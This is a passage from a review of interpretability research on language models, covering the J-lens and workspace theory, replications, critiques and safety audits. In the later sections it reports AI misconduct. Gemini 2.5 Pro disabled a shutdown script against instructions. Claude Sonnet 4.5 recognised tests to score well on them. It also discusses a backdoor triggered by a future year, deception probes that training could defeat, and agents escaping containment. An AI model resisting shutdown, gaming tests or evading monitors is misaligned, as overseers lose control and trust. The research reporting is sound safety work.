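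Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the animal swap had worked because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The order of steps was also visible in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens at successively later layers.

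These tests leave open whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. The researchers therefore built a vector for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 6% to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item the model had thought of: replacement among its top five outputs | Two-step questions: answer fits the replacement |
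|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space activity held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The method nearly guarantees the naming results, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make particular words more likely. The two-step questions are a better test, because the model never has to output the intermediate concept. On those questions, a small part of the representation accounted for most of the effect.

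The evidence for flexible use is weaker. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent, as expected if several operations read the same representation. But across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the lens had barely detected the original concept. The model may handle those concepts outside the J-space, or the J-lens vector may be a poor match for the direction the model uses.

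### What fluent language does not need

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that some tasks should not use the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French when asked, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into it. Results were similar across eight passages.

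"Spanish" appeared in the lens in all of these tasks, so recording alone would have suggested that the model used it in all of them. One weakness is that the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still have drawn on unaltered activations at the tokens of the passage when it wrote the continuation.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. A model that continues text with a fixed line width must track how many characters a line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such text, no number appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position did not change where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers did appear in the J-space, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same information can therefore guide behaviour without appearing in the J-space and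 enter it when a question requires it, unless the lens fails to detect the form that line-breaking uses.

The researchers also ablated the J-space more broadly, removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammaticality and finding answers in a passage. On analogies, summaries, translation, trivia and sonnets, it fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

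Harder tasks might simply be more sensitive to damage. But on school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, which is some evidence against this explanation. Neuropsychologists would also want a double dissociation, which here would require a second intervention that disrupts fluent continuation but leaves the reasoning intact.

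Performance on trivia and translation fell, although one might expect both to be automatic for a language model, which has practised them on enormous amounts of text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's automatic tasks could be defined as those that do not depend on the J-space, but this would make the theory's prediction true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they would need to do so for selectivity to be a real test.

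### Comparison with the brain's workspace

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes three separate assessments by outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond to the work. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see close parallels with the brain's workspace in the J-space's reportability, limited capacity, wide influence and role in deliberate reasoning. They also name several features of the brain's workspace that the J-space lacks or has not been shown to have.

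One is ignition. When a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, brain activity increases suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and spreads widely, while a weaker stimulus produces a local response that dies away. Dehaene and Naccache found no evidence of this in the first draft and suggested a test with ambiguous inputs. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two countries, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

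mixed embedding = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

As α rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from B to A. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, activations stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other. This matches the prediction, but the whole activation vector also switched, and the J-space switched only somewhat more quickly. Deep networks may sharpen ambiguous inputs for reasons unrelated to a workspace.

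Language models also largely lack the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers, and feeding the model's own text back into it, could partly make up for this, but they still regard the lack of self-sustained activity as a key difference.

The theory also predicts dedicated cells with long axons and a particular distribution across the cortex. The J-space has no dedicated units and is instead a set of directions in the same units that hold everything else, which fits superposition better than it fits the original theory. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine could have a workspace.

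Capacity is harder to compare, because several J-lens vectors can belong to one idea. About 25 vectors are typically active at once, while human working memory is usually said to hold three or four items. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any comma, and one or two in any single layer.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, meaning that the model can report and reason with them. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms for entry and use. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, connecting specialised modules. They find the evidence strong for the first claim, suggestive for the second and incomplete for the third, because nobody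 has shown that Claude has separate modules.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared mechanisms. MLP stages amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Certain attention heads also copied J-space content between positions especially well. Removing the top 1% of heads by this measure cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it. But as Butlin and colleagues point out, a method that selects directions for their effect on future words will tend to find influential ones, even if they work through unrelated mechanisms.

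### Replication on other models

Nanda and two collaborators repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 prompts to build the lens. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for some kind of "cognitive space" compelling. The individual results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
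| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The three weakest results all concern silent reasoning, where the evidence in Claude is most interesting. Nanda thinks errors in the replication or Qwen's lesser abilities could explain the failures on rhyme and arithmetic. The factual questions may have been too easy to require two steps of reasoning. The model might represent something like general Frenchness, which combines with "capital city" to give "Paris" and with "country" to give "France". Swapping "France" would then change the answer even if the model had not reasoned in two steps. The difference in timing counts against this explanation in Claude,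 but Nanda could not rule it out in Qwen.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. This is weak evidence against Gurnee and colleagues, because the main test was recovering the model's next token. They had already found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at this task in Claude, which is expected because the method is meant to find what comes before the output. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting later tokens in GPT-2 small, so it may be of little use in very small models.

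Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In Qwen, it showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on lines of poetry, puns and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The prompts were few and hand-picked, but neither the theory nor the original experiments gave a reason to look for such tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the J-space sometimes contains signs that a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention one.

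### Access and experience

The experiments concern what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in some state. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how the two relate, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences.

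The J-space seems to support language about experiences in general, whether or not the model has any of its own. In one experiment, removing part of the J-space left Claude's description of its own stream of consciousness fluent but made it more detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described how another person felt, such as someone waiting for bad news.

What the results imply about experience depends on a prior philosophical view. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of access would leave nothing further to explain, so a system with a workspace would have some degree of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues think the results make it modestly more likely that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. The theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in people. Such comparisons cannot show whether experience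 requires a condition that is present in both states, such as having a living body, and a language model might not meet every such requirement.

### Finding language units with a brain-imaging test

Researchers can also apply a test from neuroscience to language models without a theory of how the brain's parts work together. To find the brain's language network, neuroscientists compare its responses to sentences with its responses to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues made the same comparison in 18 language models and selected the units that responded much more to sentences. Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. The selected units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did. Similar tests for reasoning and social understanding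 found specialised units in some models but not others.

Here the selective units were also important, contrary to many of the results on image networks. But sentences differ from made-up words in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so the test does not show which of these the units process. Random units are also a lenient control, since many of them may do little on any task. A stricter control would use units matched for their general effect on the output.

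The analogy with brain damage is also limited. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, which shows that the brain's language network is separate from its systems for calculation. A language model receives arithmetic problems as text, so a lesion that ruins its arithmetic might only have damaged its ability to process the text.

### What the theory added

Researchers used the imaging test to select units and the workspace theory to predict what the selected representations should do. Some of those predictions could be made without the theory. Nanda argues that any network that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results in its residual stream, and that it would be efficient to store widely used concepts in a consistent form. Researchers had already used the logit lens to read intermediate concepts and redirect a model's answer.

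The theory's clearest contribution was to connect findings that could have been independent. Applied to a language model, it predicts that the model uses the same representations for report and reasoning, and that it doesn't need its representation of "Spanish" to write Spanish. The theory gave Gurnee and colleagues a reason to test both predictions, and their results mostly matched them.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested experiments that an interpretability researcher would probably not have tried. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France and had to name either France or a different country. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when it had to name a different country. In another, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that ablating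 the J-space impairs prediction of the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. This second test comes from research on conditioning, where people seem to need awareness to connect two events across a gap in time.

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when interrupted and asked to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the associated J-lens vectors raised it to 0.22. Nanda finds the technique impressive but thinks several other theories could have inspired it.

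The theory has helped less with the features that distinguish a workspace from ordinary working memory. If layers can stand in for feedback loops and directions for dedicated cells, the comparison becomes harder to refute. Competition for entry to the workspace is a better test, because Nanda's argument does not require it. Silent multi-step arithmetic was harder for Claude when it also had to hold another concept in mind, but Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know what mechanism admits one representation to the J-space and excludes another.

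## How much of a large language model can this approach explain?

Researchers can now describe most of the neurons in some language models, but they often can't say why those models gave a particular answer. Both can be true because there are several ways to measure success. Researchers can count the units that have a good description, or measure how much of the network's computation an explanation reproduces. They can also test whether an explanation predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to develop it, or whether it solves a problem better than a simpler method.

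### Four measures of success

The share of units described has risen the most, from about 1.7% of neurons in OpenAI's 2023 project to a preliminary figure of 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These are open models, and testingthewaters expects at least some of this work to transfer to the companies' private models, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

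Even a description of every unit in a large language model would leave a lot unexplained. Engineers can say what each of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502 does, but those separate descriptions would not explain how the chip draws the first frame of Donkey Kong.

Researchers measure how much of a computation an explanation reproduces by running the explanation in place of the network and seeing how much the loss rises. But Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Studying circuits of these features also requires inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which may raise the loss further.

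Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a unit only tracks whether the subject is plural, its activation on "The keys" should be interchangeable with its activation on "The dogs". If swapping them makes the model perform worse, the unit carries information that the explanation leaves out. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics.

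Any percentage of a model said to be explained also assumes an agreed way to divide its computation into parts. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks one because nobody has specified what separates one circuit from another.

Predictions about new situations have had mixed results. If a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, and this was mostly false. Even the successful predictions usually concern one intervention on one kind of prompt. Developers would like to predict what a model will do in circumstances that they didn't anticipate and its training data didn't cover, which is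 much harder.

Simple methods have often solved problems as well as elaborate ones or better, which is a large part of why DeepMind changed its strategy.

### The pessimistic case

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. They were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He wanted researchers to understand how AI systems work internally before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

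Hendrycks and Hiscott first argue that a complex system may have no short explanation. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. A summary that leaves out the exceptions is of little use for safety, because the risks often lie there.

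This is a good argument against a short, complete explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against short explanations of particular behaviours. The rule for finding an entry in an encyclopaedia fits on a page, even though the encyclopaedia doesn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations people can extract. DeepMind's team takes an intermediate view, that models have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on understanding the structure, but very little on the heuristics.

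Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (a co-author of the microprocessor study) point out that a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. The code is therefore much easier to understand than the trained network. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to study how brains develop and learn than to catalogue the cells that result.

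For language models, this suggests studying the training algorithm and data. For example, the mixture of inputs to Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron made sense to someone who had watched it develop from a detector of "iy". But knowing the learning rule is not enough to answer most questions about a particular model. Developers know the rule and still can't deduce from it whether the model will deceive a user. The training data are also far too large to serve as an explanation a person could read.

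Hendrycks and Hiscott next argue that explanations tend to look good on chosen examples and fail on others. They cite the BERT units whose meaning changed with the dataset, and a DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Researchers in that study spent months finding a group of units involved in one task, but those units accounted for less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.

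Selection is still a problem in more recent work. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Drawing prompts at random and reporting every failure would help. Gao sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

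Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the returns from more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent". Chris Potts, who was himself sceptical of Cammarata's essay, considers this kind of complaint unfair. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he gives examples of interpretability work that improved AI systems. In 2013, a method for attributing an image network's output to its parts helped researchers find a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers.

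These examples refute the claim that interpretability has had no practical use, but they are improvements in performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were mainly concerned with safety. For safety, they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Steering, a method of this kind, helped with the audit of a released model later in 2025. That result counted against their claim about usefulness but supported their recommendation of representation engineering.

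### Less than 0.01%

Objecting to Cammarata in October 2026, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. It is unclear what this is a percentage of. The figure would be far too low for the share of neurons described in the open models that Goodfire studied, and too high for the share of computation that an explanation can reproduce under the strictest tests, which Gao puts at zero. It makes most sense as an informed judgement that the field has barely begun.

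Hilton has proposed a more exact standard for very small models. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), Hilton described networks with only dozens to hundreds of parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Even these networks can be very hard to interpret fully, so the difficulty is not due to size alone.

The proposed test is to estimate a network's loss from its weights without running it on any examples. The estimate has to be at least as accurate as one from samples that uses the same amount of computation. Take a single ReLU whose input x follows a standard normal distribution. Someone who understands it can calculate its average output as

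1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Estimating one ReLU's average output from 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06. The average is easy to calculate for one ReLU, but in a network each layer changes the distribution of inputs to the next, and an approximation has to track whatever matters about that distribution. A person could pass this test only by knowing something general about the network, which a list of well-chosen examples doesn't provide.

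The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, is betting on mechanistic explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour, according to *Returning to ARC*, and Hilton isn't arguing that people should give up on them.

### DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced DeepMind's change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including their own. The obstacles they list include compensation and the approximation error of autoencoders, which shows no sign of going away. Models had also become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks.

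The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it measured the wrong thing. It tracked how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Nobody knew what level of error would be good enough, so the team could not tell from a better score whether it was getting closer to understanding models.

It now recommends choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then finding a "proxy task" on current models that tests whether a method helps reach that goal. It also recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort and developing new ones only when those fail.

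For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. The terminal contained a shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had planned to look inside the network if necessary, but they didn't need to.

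This is strong evidence about Gemini in that situation, because the explanation predicted which change to the prompt would work. It doesn't generalise to every model, since the research group Palisade found in follow-up work that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

Other comparisons mostly favoured simple methods too:

| Problem | Simple method | Result |
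|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful intent in prompts | Linear probe | Beat autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
| Stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests | Steering vector from one pair of prompts | Autoencoder features did not beat it |
| Getting a model to reveal secret knowledge | Writing the first words of its answer for it | Among the best methods available |
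| Detecting personal information | Other classifiers | Autoencoder features seemed better overall but lost on English-only text |

Autoencoders did help when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers using them to study false answers found features that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or place. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Nobody had searched for features with that effect, so this is better evidence than a steering vector built to produce it.

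Some people objected that the announcement gave up too much. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another replied that modest steps produce the vast majority of progress and could substantially reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much to prioritise it. But they think it is overrepresented relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work.

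*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection. Research on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and under the new approach it has to compete with methods that need fewer. Projects will survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not they produce any understanding. This worry is fair for methods that work only under present conditions. For example, reading a model's reasoning is useful only while the model writes down the reasons that matter.

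### The case for full reverse engineering

Gao compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements. Each statement reveals a little, and the programmer can be misled for a long time. A proper debugger often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works will have a better idea of when it will stop working.

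A commenter on Gao's essay adds that training a model against a signal may make the signal useless. If developers train a model until a deception probe stops reacting, the model may learn to represent deception in a way that the probe can't detect. A fuller explanation of the model might let them find and correct the cause of the deception instead.

Training sparse networks, which have far fewer connections, can make full explanations easier. In an ordinary network, a layer of 1,000 units feeding another layer of 1,000 has a million connections. If training limits each unit to five inputs, there are 5,000, and a researcher can trace where a signal came from. The 26 heads in the name task circuit have 1,664 channels in total (64 each), but Gao reports that half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in sparse networks.

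These circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which Gao's team replaced everything outside a circuit with its average over the whole range of training text. The easier test uses averages over similar prompts, which preserve whatever those prompts have in common.

The comparison isn't exact, because Gao's team trained new networks rather than explaining an existing one. Random neurons and connections in the sparse networks were also much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits, so the problem of selection remains. Gao doesn't expect the method to scale to the strongest models, but hopes to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to interpret larger ones. Researchers might also be able to link a sparse network to a small part of an ordinary one.

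Weight decomposition starts from a network that already exists. Suppose that one of its weight matrices, written row by row, is

W = [2 1; 0 1] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 1; 0 1]

On the input (3, 0), W gives (6, 0), and the first piece alone gives the same result. On the input (0, 3), W gives (3, 3), and only the second piece is needed. A decomposition method searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Each piece may be a separate operation the network has learned.

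Gao considers two such methods, APD and SPD, promising. Their pieces have to add up to the network's own weights, which ties them to the network more directly than an autoencoder's features. But infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, and the methods select among them by favouring sets that use few pieces at a time. That preference is an assumption about how networks are organised, much like the one behind sparse autoencoders.

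Full reverse engineering would take an enormous amount of work, and AI agents could do much of it. Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people could not manage, and Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to write descriptions of neurons. Agents make a long explanation more feasible than it was when an expert needed several minutes per neuron.

Automating the experiments can also produce more errors, because testing more hypotheses gives more false alarms, as in the scan of the dead salmon. Agents can also write a plausible but wrong account that an ablation wouldn't contradict, as GPT-5 did when it misdescribed the S-inhibition heads. Anyone who automates the experiments therefore needs to automate the controls too, including null models and tests on new inputs.

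### Audits of released models

The clearest practical success so far is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

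The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. They still learned that the 0% score was misleading, which they could not have learned from the score alone.

The 8% is harder to interpret. The vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that adding or subtracting it caused some of the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail in one of the scenarios, so a researcher who chose the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would get an inflated result. Donnelly and colleagues give another reason for caution, having found that a direction can be very effective for steering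 and useless for prediction.

Audits also use methods that don't look inside the model, such as reading transcripts. DeepMind's team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of being tested and some odd expressions of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". The model's safety report briefly discussed this work.

Researchers can practise auditing on models with known hidden properties. In one exercise, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Autoencoders helped, but the auditors also had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate text search. There may be no such documents in a real audit.

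Newer tools, such as the J-lens and natural language autoencoders, give auditors more places to look. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the sentences natural language autoencoders produce can describe thoughts the model didn't have, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. An auditor can still use such a sentence as a lead and check it with an intervention.

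All of these methods can find a hidden tendency, but none can rule one out. A probe may detect nothing because it was trained on the wrong kind of deception, and a second pathway may be active only in circumstances that the auditors did not try. A comment on Gao's essay argues that answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. Nanda, quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, doesn't see a realistic way for interpretability to give the robust guarantees that some people want from it.

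More testing doesn't solve this problem if the behaviour is rare enough. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, ten thousand random tests would miss it 99% of the time, but a billion conversations with the public would contain about a thousand cases. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton also discusses a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of ordinary conversations from earlier years, however large, would reveal this.

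Hilton considers methods that look inside the model more promising here than methods that only observe its outputs, because the former might estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred in a test. Hilton's team has tried several such methods on transformers with one to four layers. If they worked on large models, they could provide some of the reassurance that current audits can't, though they would only estimate the probability of an event, not prove that it can't happen.

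### Long outputs, tools and many agents

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. When a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before it answers, it makes 2,000 such choices. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, so a mistake in the third sentence of the reasoning might be the reason for the final answer.

Patching also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose that, after an intervention, the model has a 99% chance at each step of writing the same token as it would have otherwise. A 500-token answer then has less than a 1% chance of staying the same. Once two answers differ, position 300 in one no longer corresponds to position 300 in the other, so a researcher can't simply copy an activation between them.

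The model also usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Gradients cannot pass through this random choice, so ordinary attribution patching does not work across many tokens. Researchers instead have to generate many continuations with and without the intervention and compare how often each outcome occurs.

Some questions about long outputs become easier at a coarser level. In a project that DeepMind's team supervised, researchers wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared its next-token probabilities p with the probabilities q of the model from before this training:

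difference = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ)

The difference between the older and newer models was small at most positions and large at a few, often at the start of a sentence where the newer model went back over its work, such as one beginning with "Wait". Given the "Wait", the older model could continue reasonably well by itself. The researchers therefore let the older model write the text and used the newer one only to signal when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the newer model's performance. Much of what the training added was apparently better timing in using an ability the model already had. The researchers learned this without tracing a circuit, but the result doesn't explain how the newer model determines when to go back.

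When a model uses tools, some causes of its behaviour lie outside the network. A coding agent may run a program, read an error message and change its plan. The program is not part of the model, so no graph of the model's features can show why the message appeared. To test whether the message mattered, a researcher has to change it and let the agent continue, which can take hours if the task is long.

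When many agents interact, the cause of a failure may not lie in any single run of the model. In the summer of 2026, groups of agents built by leading companies broke out of containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge, according to the MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* summarises. One agent might write a harmless note to a shared file, a second might misread it, and hundreds more might act on the misreading. A probe for deception on each agent could correctly detect nothing, because no agent was deceiving anyone. Investigators would have to find the note and trace its effects from agent to agent before they knew which of perhaps millions of forward passes to examine.
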